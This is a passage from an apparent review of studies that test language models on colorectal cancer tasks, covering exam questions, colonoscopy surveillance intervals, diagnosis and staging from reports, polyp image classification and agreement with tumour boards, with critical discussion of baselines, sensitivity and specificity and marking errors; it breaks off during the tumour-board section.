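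A model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, so lack of knowledge can't explain a lower score. Either the model picked wrong options more often than chance would, or the marking counted some correct answers as wrong. The ban on explanations can't explain a lower score either. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which step-by-step reasoning raised medical accuracy by 15% to 20%, but losing that benefit should at worst reduce a model to guessing.

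The result also differs from those of other tests. 2 Minute Medicine summarises an earlier study in *JAMA Network Open* in which language models did well on exam-style multiple-choice questions about cancer, although about 82% of their wrong answers had a medium or high likelihood of causing moderate or severe harm. Recent models have also scored low on a benchmark of 2,005 colorectal treatment decisions, but a low score on hard decisions is easier to explain than a score below chance.

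### Possible explanations

The models may have had false beliefs that the wrong options exploited, as the radiotherapy example suggests. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers, is drawn to a particular wrong option on a share m, and guesses the rest. Its score s is then

s = k + (1 − k − m)/4, so m = 1 − 4s + 3k.

For Qwen3-Max, the share of questions that misled the model (m) is about 45% if it knew none of the answers, and about 75% if it knew one in ten. For a given score, the more answers a model knew, the more questions must have misled it. A test full of trick questions could produce such shares, but they are very high for questions adapted from a guideline.

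A marking error would produce low scores more easily. If the letters in the answer key didn't match the order of the options shown to the models, a model that knew the answers could score lower than one that guessed. Some questions may also have had several correct letters, and a model told to give one letter could never match the key on those. If they made up about 45% of the test, guessing would produce a score like Qwen3-Max's. However, the questions that the podcast hosts read out appear to have single answers.

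Some of the recorded errors may also have been lost replies. Many recent models generate reasoning before their visible answer, and the podcast hosts doubt that the prompt would have stopped this. If a length limit cut off the output before the letter appeared, the researchers might have recorded the blank as an error. Blanks can't explain every error, since some wrong answers were specific options, such as 3 cm for the surgical margin.

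The language of the questions matters less here. A model that couldn't understand them would score close to 25%, not 14%.

AJMC, epocrates and Code & Cure do not report the language of the test, whether any question had several correct answers, how the researchers scored the replies, or who checked the answer key. Their accounts do give some reasons for suspicion. On one question, the models defined a pT1 tumour (T1 as judged by a pathologist) as one confined to the inner lining of the bowel. The definition in the key, a tumour that has invaded the layer beneath, is correct and appears in many medical texts. It would be surprising if such recent models had not learned it, although the phrase "early colorectal cancer" in the question may have led them to the wrong answer.

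Another question asked where colorectal cancer ranked among new cancers in China, according to a 2020 statistics report. The podcast hosts say the models often wrongly chose second. However, *Shanghai plan for early screening, diagnosis and treatment of colorectal cancer* (Zhao, 2024) also ranks it second, while other Chinese publications rank it third. The answer key may match the report named in the question, but this needs checking.

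The answer key was also based on a guideline that was no longer the latest when the study appeared. Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Interpretation of the Diagnosis and treatment norms for colorectal cancer in China*, report that a new edition came out in November 2025. The new edition might change a few answers about treatment, but not the meaning of pT1.

Chen and colleagues also found that the models missed easy questions as often as hard ones, and took this as a sign that the models were generating plausible text without clinical logic. A faulty answer key or lost replies could produce the same pattern. Difficulty ratings that reflect what people find hard could also produce it, since a model may recall an obscure rule as easily as a familiar one.

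The models' individual replies would help separate these explanations. Counting the letters each model chose would reveal blank answers and might show a mismatch with the answer key. If all six models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong, a colorectal specialist could check that question against the guideline. Researchers could also repeat the test with the options in a different order and give the same questions to doctors. If specialists also scored below 25%, the questions or the marking would almost certainly be at fault.

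## Screening, follow-up and next-step cases scored against guidelines

Most colorectal studies that score patient cases against a guideline are about when a patient should have the next colonoscopy. Doctors routinely make this decision and often depart from the guideline, so a reliable program would be useful.

### How polyps determine the next colonoscopy

Most of these studies use the 2020 guidelines of the US Multi-Society Task Force on Colorectal Cancer, a joint body of digestive specialists' societies. *Recommendations for Follow-Up After Colonoscopy and Polypectomy* (Gupta, Lieberman and colleagues, 2020) sorts patients by the number, size and histology (appearance under a microscope) of their polyps. An adenoma counts as advanced if it measures at least 10 mm, has a villous (finger-like) growth pattern, or shows high-grade dysplasia (cells that look close to cancerous).

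*Projected long-term effects of colorectal cancer screening disruptions following the COVID-19 pandemic* lists the shortest interval after a first colonoscopy for each number and size of adenomas. *Comparing ChatGPT3.5 and Bard recommendations for colonoscopy intervals* (Amini, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the full ranges.

| Finding | Next colonoscopy |
|---|---|
| No polyps, or only hyperplastic (harmless) polyps under 10 mm | 10 years |
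| 1–2 adenomas, none advanced | 7–10 years |
| 3–4 adenomas, none advanced | 3–5 years |
| 5–10 adenomas, or any advanced adenoma | 3 years |
| More than 10 adenomas | 1 year |

Serrated polyps, another type that can become cancerous, have separate rules. All the intervals apply only if the doctor reached the far end of the colon, could see any polyp larger than 5 mm and removed every polyp completely. For patients with a family history of colorectal cancer, the doctor has to work out one interval from the polyps and another from the family history, then use the shorter one.

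Suppose that a 60-year-old woman has a complete first colonoscopy with a clean bowel. The doctor removes three polyps, and the pathologist reports a 6 mm adenoma, an 8 mm adenoma and a 3 mm hyperplastic polyp. The interval follows in four steps:

1. The hyperplastic polyp is too small to count, which leaves two adenomas.
2. Both are smaller than 10 mm.
3. Neither has villous growth or high-grade dysplasia, so neither is advanced.
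4. No close relative has had colorectal cancer, so the polyps alone decide.

A woman who had two adenomas, the larger measuring 8 mm, and one hyperplastic polyp is due for her next colonoscopy in seven to ten years. If a model counted the hyperplastic polyp as a third adenoma, its answer would be three to five years. If the larger adenoma had measured 10 mm, the correct answer would be three years. If her brother had developed colorectal cancer at 55, she would need a colonoscopy after five years, because the Task Force's separate screening advice sets that interval for people with such a relative.

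### Opposite conclusions from one team

A team at the University of Southern California (USC) ran two of the largest studies and reached opposite conclusions. Guts and Growth's *ChatGPT4 Outperforms GI Docs for Postcolonoscopy Surveillance Advice* (2024) summarises the first, in which Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the records of 505 consecutive patients from early 2023. According to USC, they pasted in the clinical text word for word. GPT-4's recommended interval before the next colonoscopy matched that of a panel applying the Task Force rules in 85.7% of cases, compared with 75.4% for the intervals gastroenterologists had recommended in practice. GPT-4 recommended the next colonoscopy too early in 44 cases and too late in 26.

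In the second study, Amini and colleagues tested two free models, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, on 549 colonoscopies from a public safety-net hospital and a private one. They told each model to use the 2020 rules, without including the text, and gave it the patient's history, any family history, and the colonoscopy and pathology reports. GPT-3.5's answers matched the panel's in 60.4% of cases (kappa 0.32) and Bard's in 50.0% (kappa 0.22). The team concluded that neither model was accurate enough to set intervals on its own.

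The difference is most likely due to the model, since the team, guideline and type of input were much the same. Tian and colleagues also cite GPT-4's greater capability.

The scores themselves are less informative than they look, because most patients in the second study needed no early return. The panel recommended ten years for 273 of them, seven to ten years for 148 and five to ten years for 4. The researchers counted any answer within the panel's range as correct, so a program that always said "ten years" would have agreed with the panel in

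(273 + 148 + 4) / 549 = 77.4% of cases.

This program would have beaten both models without reading any of the cases. It would also have been dangerous, because it would have called back all the other 124 patients too late. GPT-3.5 was too late for only 59 patients and too early for 156. Bustamante-Balén's (2025) editorial on the study, *Between hype and hard evidence*, describes the models' accuracy as only slightly better than chance. Random guessing among half a dozen intervals would do much worse than 50%, and the constant answer is a harder baseline to beat.

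If the patients in the first study had a similar mix of findings, always answering "ten years" would have scored about as well as the gastroenterologists, and GPT-4 would have scored about eight points higher. Studies of this task should report how many patients fell into each interval and how many of the model's errors would have delayed follow-up.

GPT-3.5's errors also suggest that it was using old rules, even though the prompt named the Task Force's 2020 edition. It recommended "five to ten years" for 91 patients, while the panel did so for four. That was the Task Force's 2012 interval for one or two small adenomas, which the 2020 edition changed to seven to ten years. The old interval could explain more than half of the 156 early recommendations.

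GPT-3.5's late follow-up recommendations are more worrying than its early ones because they tended to affect the patients with the most to lose from waiting. Patients for whom it recommended follow-up too late had an average of 2.3 adenomas, compared with 0.6 among those for whom it recommended follow-up too early.

The layout of the reports had no clear effect. Doctors at the safety-net hospital used a standard format, and those at the private hospital wrote free text. GPT-3.5 did equally well at both, while Bard did worse at the hospital with the standard format (45.7% versus 54.3%).

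### The doctors in the comparison

The panel in the second study consisted of two of the paper's authors, a specialist and a doctor in the third year of specialist training. Each applied the rules to every case, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. That colleague later checked a tenth of the cases and agreed with 95% of the panel's answers. If about one answer in 20 is open to dispute, even a perfect model may not score much above 95%.

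The panel had set out to apply one guideline, while the gastroenterologists whom GPT-4 outscored were treating patients and may have had reasons to depart from it. Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions* that doctors also often get intervals wrong because they choose one before the pathology results arrive and don't update it afterwards. GPT-4 always had the pathology report. Its higher score shows that it followed the guideline more closely than the doctors' routine advice did, but not that it understood the rules better.

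*Emerging applications of NLP and large language models in gastroenterology and hepatology* describes a test by Pereyra and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged 4.5 out of 10 on screening and surveillance questions, while physicians who used an app to look up answers averaged 7.7.

### Supplying the guideline

In 2024, Lim and colleagues put 62 invented cases to GPT-4 three times, with and without the guideline text. GPT-4 recommended the correct interval 51% of the time without the text and 79% with it, according to the same review, so the text cut errors by more than half.

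Reviews of the study disagree about how well GPT-4 identified high-risk features, which makes the remaining errors harder to explain. *Emerging applications of NLP and large language models in gastroenterology and hepatology* reports 79% accuracy when GPT-4 had the text. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, report that it missed no features and invented extra ones in only two cases. If Gong and colleagues are right, GPT-4 usually read the case correctly but misapplied the rule it had been given. Tian and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as high or serious, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

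A later study that put the rules in the prompt had better results. *Use of Large Language Models to Determine the Surveillance Colonoscopy Interval* (Acharya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,000 real cases from two US academic centres. The model was given the Task Force's rules and the "impressions", the short conclusions of the colonoscopy and pathology reports. Its accuracy averaged 94.6% over ten runs of the full set in early 2025.

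Average accuracy was 95.8% for patients with one to three polyps and 88.2% for those with four or more. The error rate was nearly three times as high in the second group, where a short interval is more often needed. The study included no run without the rules, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from them and how much from the newer model. Using the impressions also made the task easier, because a doctor had already picked out the main findings.

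Garg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o do more of this work. Their system, Colon-Pilot, reads the colonoscopy and pathology reports, the family history and the diagnosis recorded before the procedure. It extracts the findings in a fixed format and recommends an interval under the 2020 rules. The prompt gives the model a professional role and worked examples, and instructs it to reason step by step. Tian and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as low, but their review gives no accuracy figure for the system.

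### Separating reading from deciding

Zecevic and colleagues used a language model, Phi-4, only to read the reports and left the decision to ordinary program code. Phi-4 is a fairly small open model from Microsoft that can run on a hospital's own computers. Through a series of four prompts, it divides the pathology report by specimen pot, matches each pot to the doctor's description of the polyp, and records details such as size, diagnosis and whether the doctor removed the polyp completely. The code then applies the British guidelines to set the follow-up interval. If the interval is wrong, a doctor can see whether the model misread a fact or the code misapplied a rule. When the guidelines change, only the code needs updating.

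The system recommended the right follow-up for 96 of 100 patients at one English hospital trust and 93 of 100 at another. Many cases were easy, since 113 of the 200 patients needed no follow-up. The system identified 19 of the 21 patients who needed a colonoscopy after three years and wrongly put six others in this group. Among the details it extracted, it was weakest on polyps that the doctor had seen but not removed.

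The table compares the studies that report a score.

| Study | Cases | Input | Model | Agreement with the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorelik and colleagues (2023) | 20 scenarios | Structured reports or free-text notes | GPT-4 | 90% |
| Lim and colleagues (2024) | 62 invented cases | Case description | GPT-4 | 51% |
| Lim and colleagues (2024) | The same 62 | Case description and guideline text | GPT-4 | 79% |
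| Chang and colleagues (2024) | 505 patients | Records, word for word | GPT-4 | 85.7% |
| Amini and colleagues | 549 patients | Records, word for word | GPT-3.5 | 60.4% |
| Amini and colleagues | The same 549 | Records, word for word | Bard | 50.0% |
| Acharya and colleagues | 1,000 patients | Report conclusions and the rules | GPT-4o | 94.6% |
| Zecevic and colleagues | 200 patients at two trusts | Full reports, with the rules in code | Phi-4 | 96% and 93% |

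GPT-4's scores in the table range from 51% to 90%, so the choice of model doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy. The choice of cases probably matters a great deal. Consecutive patients mostly have normal findings or one or two small polyps, while researchers who invent cases tend to cover the rare guideline rules as well as the common ones. A model that applies only the common rules correctly would score well on consecutive patients and badly on invented cases.

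Gorelik and colleagues' 90% is also imprecise because it is based on only 20 answers, 18 of which followed the guidelines. The true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. *The Application of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* also reports that 85% of the answers both followed the guidelines and satisfied two endoscopists. GPT-4 gave similar advice in 95% of the scenarios whether it received structured findings or free-text notes.

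Bustamante-Balén cites evidence that a more advanced model improves results more than a better prompt does. That may be true of rewording a prompt, but Lim and colleagues added information, which made a larger difference on their cases than most rewording would be expected to make.

### The same cases in four countries

In *Dr. LLM Will See You Now*, Zeng, Steinke and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4.5 in April 2025 from Hamilton in Canada, Verona in Italy, Cluj-Napoca in Romania, and London. The 54 invented cases covered who should be screened, what a test result means and when to repeat the examination. The prompts named no medical society, so the model had to choose the right country's guidelines. Answers that left out key details or contained minor inaccuracies counted as partly correct.

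| Country | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 34 (63%) | 15 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 30 (56%) | 17 | 7 |
| Canada | 27 (50%) | 23 | 4 |
| Romania | 22 (41%) | 32 | 0 |

Most of the imperfect answers were partly correct. In one of the clear errors, ChatGPT advised yearly screening for a 65-year-old who had had polyps removed, although the guidelines recommended a three-year interval. In the UK, the model often misread the surveillance intervals. Some replies had a confident heading that did not match the recommendation below it, which could mislead a surgeon who was skimming.

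The ranking of countries is weak evidence of where ChatGPT works best. Because the Italian and Romanian guidelines had gaps, two surgeons in each of those countries judged the replies by local practice. In Romania, the surgeons marked each of the last 24 cases in the published list "partly correct". Such a long run suggests that they had no firm standard for those cases, rather than that the model made 24 separate small mistakes. Italy's higher score may likewise reflect looser marking.

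Language made almost no difference to accuracy. The Italian team got 35 correct answers in Italian and 34 in English, and the Romanian team got 22 in each language. In these cases, at least, the errors came from the content of the advice rather than the translation.

The scores were probably higher because the team refined its prompts on the study's own questions. One researcher spent about 12 hours rewording them until ChatGPT reliably gave a specific recommendation. A surgeon who typed a question once might get a vaguer answer. The kind of user matters too. In a 2024 test by Huo and colleagues, which *Emerging applications of NLP and large language models in gastroenterology and hepatology* summarises, ChatGPT followed screening guidelines in 77.8% of cases posed by a clinician and 55.6% of those posed by a patient. The test had only nine cases, so the gap may amount to two answers.

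GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the newest model in any of these studies. The work published in 2026 used GPT-4o and Phi-4, both from 2024. No study appears to have tested a model released in 2026 on these screening and surveillance cases.

### Next steps in treating colon cancer

Tests on treatment cases use the same design with a longer guideline. Kaiser, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and consistency of publicly available Large Language Models*, wrote 27 colon cancer scenarios from the NCCN guidelines and asked for the next step in management. They gave each scenario twice to ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and twice to Microsoft Copilot, and compared the 108 replies with answers written by clinicians. The results describe versions of these tools that are now out of date.

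Only 39 replies (36%) were completely correct. The two chatbots performed almost identically:

| Chatbot | Completely correct | Missing information | Inaccurate or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20 of 54 (37%) | 21 (39%) | 13 (24%) |
| Copilot | 19 of 54 (35%) | 20 (37%) | 15 (28%) |

(The paper's abstract gives 14 inaccurate replies for ChatGPT, but only 13 fits both its percentage and the overall total. The figures for completely correct replies are what remains after subtracting the other two groups.)

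Omissions outnumbered errors, as they did when Peng and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 against a book. The chatbots left things out even though their answers were far longer, averaging 251 words for ChatGPT and 271 for Copilot, compared with 34 for the clinicians. A busy doctor would have had to search a page of text for one decision, and about a quarter of the replies contained errors.

Kaiser and colleagues repeated each question because a chatbot that changes its advice from day to day is hard to trust, even if its average score is good. Variation is easier to control when researchers run the model themselves. Zecevic and colleagues set the temperature to zero and got identical results in all five runs. Patients and doctors who use an ordinary chatbot usually can't set the temperature.

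### What the cases leave out

In nearly all these cases, the researchers had already established that the guideline applied. Amini and colleagues excluded 440 colonoscopies for reasons that included poor bowel preparation, inflammatory bowel disease, inherited polyp syndromes and inadequate records. In a clinic, someone has to notice such problems before looking up an interval, but the study did not test whether the models could.

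In the study by Zecevic and colleagues, a gastroenterologist read the complete medical records of 127 consecutive patients and decided what follow-up each needed. For 32 of them (25%), the polyp rules were not enough, for example because the patient had already had bowel cancer or belonged in another monitoring programme. The system received only the latest colonoscopy and pathology reports, so it could not take account of an earlier cancer that was missing from them.

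Among the other 95 patients, the system chose the right follow-up for 88, while the hospital had booked it correctly for 75. The system would have left 3 patients with too little follow-up, compared with 13 under the hospital's bookings. This is good evidence that such a tool could catch missed appointments, but weaker evidence about doctors' judgement, since a doctor may have chosen the right interval and the booking may have failed later. A single gastroenterologist set the reference answers.

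Each case is also scored as if it had one right answer. A surveillance rule usually gives one interval or range, and a next-step question can be written so that only one branch of the NCCN guidelines fits. But real patients may be too frail for another colonoscopy or prefer not to have one.

The scoring did little to reward responses that requested missing information. When a doctor had left the family history blank, Amini and colleagues left it blank in the prompt, even though a relative with cancer could have changed the interval. The panel still set an interval for every patient. When a model referred the decision back to the gastroenterologist, the researchers recorded "no answer" and excluded the case from that model's score.

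## Diagnosis and staging from case texts and reports

Studies use the word "diagnosis" for naming a disease from a case history, extracting facts such as the tumour's stage from a report, and judging an image. A model that reads pathology reports well may still fail to recognise cancer from a patient's symptoms.

### Naming the disease from a case history

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The Diagnostic Ability of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 in Surgery*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on published Chinese case reports of intestinal cancer. They collected 316 reports from 1982 to 2023, removed the diagnoses and translated the rest into English. They excluded 30 reports because information was missing or the diagnosis conflicted with international criteria. Between August and November 2023, they asked each model three times per case for the most likely primary and secondary diagnoses. Three senior colorectal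 surgeons compared the answers with the published diagnoses.

GPT-4 gave the right primary diagnosis 97.2% of the time and GPT-3.5 85.5%. For secondary diagnoses (the patient's other conditions), GPT-4 named an average of 90.8% of the published list and GPT-3.5 named 61.7%. The scoring didn't penalize models for adding conditions the patient didn't have, so a long list of guesses could score well.

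The task was also easier than it sounds, because the texts included the pathologist's findings and what the surgeon saw during the operation, as well as symptoms and blood results. By the time those findings were available, the patient's doctors already knew it was cancer. Some of the reports may also have been in the models' training text, although the translation makes word-for-word recall less likely.

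The surgeons sorted the errors by the kind of information behind the correct diagnosis. GPT-4's errors most often involved symptoms, followed by laboratory results. The published figures support this order but little else. If each category was scored 0 or 1, as intended, GPT-4's symptom scores, which averaged 0.33, could have a standard deviation of at most 0.47. The paper reports 0.877, so its averages can't be percentages of cases.

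### Sensitivity, specificity and the choice of cases

Every patient in the study had intestinal cancer. A program that always answered "bowel cancer" would have named the disease in all 286 cases without reading them, provided the surgeons accepted such a general answer. To expose a program like that, a diagnostic test needs two measures:

sensitivity = patients with cancer whom the test identifies / all patients with cancer

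specificity = patients without cancer whom the test clears / all patients without cancer

GPT-4 had a sensitivity of 97.2%, but its specificity is unknown because Liu and colleagues included nobody without cancer. Even a program that always answered "bowel cancer" would have a sensitivity of 100%, with a specificity of zero.

Specificity matters a lot when few of the people tested have the disease. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about bleeding or a change in bowel habit, and 30 of them have colorectal cancer. A model with a sensitivity of 97% would find 29 of the 30. Its specificity would determine how many of the other 970 it wrongly identified as having cancer.

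| Specificity | Cancers found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 29 | 10 | 74% |
| 90% | 29 | 97 | 23% |
| 50% | 29 | 485 | 6% |

A doctor might accept 126 colonoscopies to find 29 cancers, but 514 would hardly be better than examining everyone. The problem is worse for early-onset colorectal cancer, which occurs before age 50. If only 3 of 1,000 younger patients with symptoms had cancer, a test with 90% specificity would give about 100 false alarms.

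The sensitivity would probably fall as well, because patients in published case reports have usually had a full set of tests, and Liu and colleagues removed the incomplete reports. A patient at a first appointment may have only tiredness and a low blood count. Spectrum bias is the distortion that arises when the cases in a test are clearer than those in practice. It can inflate specificity too, for example if the people without cancer are healthy volunteers instead of patients with inflammatory bowel disease, which causes similar symptoms.

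A fairer test would take consecutive patients with symptoms, give the model only what the doctor knew at the first visit, and compare its answers with the later colonoscopy results. It would also have doctors answer the same cases, which Liu and colleagues did not do. None of the 37 studies that Tian and colleagues list has this design, so we have little basis for estimating how well any model would identify colorectal cancer among patients with symptoms.

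Even a study that includes patients without the condition can mislead if it has too few of them. *Large Language Model Morphology-to-Genotype Inference for Microsatellite Instability* (Mimna V M, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 could identify MSI-high tumours from 50 pathology reports, half of which described such tumours. If a model had a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, then 80% of the tumours it called MSI-high in this set would be MSI-high. But among 100 rectal cancers, of which perhaps 10 are MSI-high, it would correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag 18, so only 31% of its positive calls would be right.

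### Explaining a pathology report

A model can help by explaining a report that already contains the diagnosis. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model answers medical questions about standard pathology reports*, built a website that converts a photographed report into text and passes it to GPT-3.5. They used the reports of five patients who had surgery in Shanghai for colorectal cancer without distant spread. The model answered six questions about each report, covering the tumour type, the stage, the results of protein staining, further treatment, prognosis and follow-up. A gastroenterologist and a pathologist used the NCCN guidelines to write answers to the same questions.

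Six gastroenterologists rated answers from GPT-3.5 and from specialists out of 7 for scientific adequacy. GPT-3.5 scored higher than the specialists on tumour type (6.2 versus 5.8) and stage (6.0 versus 5.4), but lower on treatment after surgery (5.4 versus 6.2). Seven outpatients found GPT-3.5's explanation of the stage easier to understand than the specialists' (5.1 versus 3.8), but found its treatment answers harder to understand.

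The specialists' answers about stage averaged 37 words, while the model's averaged 202. The model may have scored higher because it explained what the stage meant, while the specialists only stated it. The treatment question required a decision based on a guideline, and the model's longer answers did not help there. The ratings also don't measure how often GPT-3.5 misread a report, because the team checked that the model's replies represented the reports accurately before anyone rated them.

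### Staging from scan reports

Radiologists often describe a tumour in free text without stating every part of the TNM stage. In a 2025 South Korean pilot study, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 such reports from abdominal CT and rectal MRI scans. They asked it to give the tumour's location and clinical stage (the stage before surgery) and explain its reasoning. Tian and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as low but do not report its scores.

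Chizhikova, López-Úbeda and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic TNM staging of colorectal cancer radiology reports using pre-trained language models*, took a more specialised approach with 1,319 Spanish MRI reports. Their system uses RoBERTa, an older kind of language model that sorts text into categories and does not write replies. It had learned from Spanish biomedical and clinical text, and the team trained it further on reports labelled with the correct stage. They measured performance with the F1 score:

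F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best version of the system had average F1 scores of 0.75 for T, 0.88 for N and 0.68 for M, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision and recall. For stage T3, precision is the share of reports labelled T3 that are T3, and recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of T3 reports that the system labels T3. The team gave every stage equal weight in the average, so a rare stage counted as much as a common one.

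Tian and colleagues report that this specialised model did better than general GPT models, and conclude that better prompts can't replace training on medical text in the right language. A later study, *Value of the DeepSeek-R1 large language model in extracting structured data* (Xie, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to doubt this. They tested a general reasoning model from 2025, with and without the staging rules in the prompt, on rectal MRI reports from one Chinese hospital, translated into English. Accuracy in the table is the share of reports given the right stage, and the Spanish figures come from their paper.

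| System | T stage correct | N stage correct |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised Spanish model (Chizhikova and colleagues) | 84% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 without staging rules (Xie and colleagues) | 72.3% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with staging rules (Xie and colleagues) | 86.5% | 95.0% |

The two DeepSeek results come from the same 325 reports, so they are good evidence that the rules helped. The rules halved the errors in T and removed more than three-quarters of those in N. The comparison with the Spanish system is much weaker, partly because the languages differ. Xie and colleagues also excluded 140 of their 465 reports, probably the hardest to stage, because the description of T or N was missing or ambiguous.

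DeepSeek-R1 was better at extracting facts than at drawing conclusions from them. It extracted items such as the tumour's size and position from 405 reports with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 97.5% for GPT-4o. Researchers had first refined the prompt on 60 other reports.

### A model as a check on the radiologist

Two other radiologists who read the descriptions in the 325 reports judged the original radiologist's concluding stage wrong in 58 of them. DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct stage for 54 of these 58 reports (93.1%) with the staging rules, and for 28 without them. The 93.1% is again a sensitivity, so it does not measure how often the model would give a wrong stage when the radiologist's was correct.

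The other results give an estimate of the number of false alarms. With the rules, the model scored below full marks on 57 of the 325 reports. At most four of these were among the 58 that it could have corrected, so the radiologist had staged at least 53 of them correctly. If every score below full marks meant a wrong stage, the model would have challenged 54 wrong stages and about 53 correct ones. Roughly half of its warnings to a radiologist would therefore be mistaken.

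Many of the low scores arose because junior radiologists had described tumours of the lower rectum as invading the serosa, an outer covering of the bowel that the lower rectum lacks. After Xie and colleagues revised the prompt, the median score on the 57 reports rose from 2 to 5 out of 5. They tested the revision on the same reports that had led to it, so the gain on new reports could be smaller.

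### When the report itself is wrong

A model can read a scan report correctly and still give the wrong stage, because scans are imperfect. *Accuracy of Clinical Staging of Localized Colon Cancer* (Emile, Horesh and colleagues, 2024) compared the stage before surgery with the pathologist's stage in 125,473 patients and found moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.61 for T and 0.51 for N. In *ASO Author Reflections* (2024), Emile and Wexner put the sensitivity of CT for cancer in the lymph nodes at 62% and its specificity at 70%, which means that CT misses 38% of patients who have cancer in their nodes and falsely indicates it in 30% of those who don't.

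DeepSeek-R1's scores don't reflect errors of this kind, because the standard was the radiologists' reading of the text. The 95.0% for N stage measures how well the model interpreted what the radiologist wrote, not the share of patients whose lymph nodes it classified correctly.

### Whether an early cancer needs further surgery

Doctors can remove some T1 cancers during a colonoscopy. They then use the pathology report to decide whether the patient also needs an operation to remove part of the bowel and the nearby lymph nodes. Guidelines recommend the operation if the report shows high-risk features, such as cancer cells in blood or lymph vessels. In *Guideline adherence in surgical decisions for T1 colorectal cancer after endoscopic resection*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain that doctors sometimes operate unnecessarily, which carries a 1.5% to 2.0% risk of death, and sometimes leave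 out a necessary operation, which may allow the cancer to progress.

The team gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek real pathology reports, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and compared their recommendations with clinicians'. The models had to find the risk features in each report and then apply the rule. Tian and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as low and list accuracy and consistency with guidelines among its measures, but again give no scores.

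A model that followed the guideline exactly would still not reliably identify who benefits from surgery. Nearly all patients whose cancer has spread to the lymph nodes meet the Japanese criteria for surgery, for example, but most patients who meet the criteria have no cancer there. A model that applied these criteria perfectly would have the same high sensitivity and low specificity for lymph node spread.

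### Judging the shape of a polyp

In all these studies, a doctor had already described in words what was visible. *Large language model for interpreting the Paris classification of colorectal polyps* (Massimi, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on images instead. The Paris classification describes a polyp's shape, which can be nearly flat or protrude into the bowel, either on a broad base (sessile) or on a stalk (pedunculated). GPT-4o and six endoscopists, three expert and three non-expert, judged the same five video frames of each of 100 polyps.

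GPT-4o distinguished flat from protruding polyps with 73% accuracy, compared with 75% for the experts and 77% for the non-experts. But 66 of the 100 polyps protruded, so answering "protruding" every time would have scored 66%. The model recognised only 12 of the 34 flat polyps (35%). The experts recognised 53%, even though endoscopists had also set the reference labels, so part of the difficulty is probably due to the classification itself.

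On the protruding polyps, GPT-4o did much worse than the doctors. It had to tell 49 sessile polyps from 17 with a stalk:

| | Accuracy | Sessile polyps recognised | Stalked polyps recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 69% | 12% |
| Experts | 76% | 73% | 82% |
| Non-experts | 77% | 73% | 88% |

GPT-4o called 15 of the 17 stalked polyps sessile. Labelling every polyp sessile would have been correct for 49 of the 66, or 74%, a higher accuracy than GPT-4o's. The experts were only two percentage points more accurate than that baseline, but they recognised most of the stalked polyps, all of which the baseline would have missed.

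GPT-4o answered three times for each polyp, and any two runs agreed on 77% of the polyps on average, compared with 67% for two experts. Asking it again would therefore often have produced the same mistake.

To look for a cause, Massimi and colleagues had the model generate pictures of polyps. The stalks it drew were stiff and upright, whereas real ones are soft and often lie along the bowel wall. The team suspects the model had seen too few stalked polyps in training. The pictures are only indirect evidence, since drawing a stalk and recognising one are different tasks. The test included only 17 stalked polyps, so the 95% confidence interval for the share GPT-4o can recognise is wide, from 1% to 36%, but even 36% is far below the experts' 82%. Newer models may do better.

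## Agreement with tumour-board decisions

Researchers test a model against a tumour board using past cases. They give the model a summary of the information the board had and compare its recommendation with the board's decision.

### What the summary already contains

By the time a case reaches the board, a pathologist has identified the cancer, a radiologist has described how far it has spread, and a surgeon may have judged whether an operation is possible. The model receives these conclusions as text and must use them to propose a plan.

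In *Concordance of ChatGPT artificial intelligence decision-making in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary meetings* (2025), Chatziisaak, Burri and colleagues tested GPT-4 at a Swiss hospital. They pasted in the original findings from colonoscopies, biopsies and scans without filtering or interpreting them. They also gave the patient's age, sex and ASA class, an anaesthetist's grade of general health that runs from I (healthy) upwards. In the prompt, they asked for the single best treatment suggestion according to the German S3 guideline, but did not include the guideline's text. In an earlier test, Choo and colleagues filtered and processed the data first.

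Adding one fact to a case summary can greatly change how often an AI agrees with the tumour board. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* (Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026) describes a test by Yılmaz and colleagues on 30 patients whose cancer had spread to the liver. The AI's recommendations matched the board's in 66.7% of cases. When the summary also stated whether surgeons might be able to remove the liver tumours, the figure rose to 93.3%. That judgement largely determines the treatment, so the fuller summary gave the AI much of the answer.

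### Gemini and MedGemma on 300 cases

In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues (2026) tested two Google models from 2025 on the cases of 300 consecutive patients whom a board in Ankara had discussed between 2022 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 is a general model, while MedGemma 27B is smaller, trained on medical data and able to run on a hospital's own computers. The researchers wrote up each case in a standard format that mirrored a board presentation. They prompted each model to act as an expert physician on a tumour board and give a main recommendation, an alternative and any further tests.

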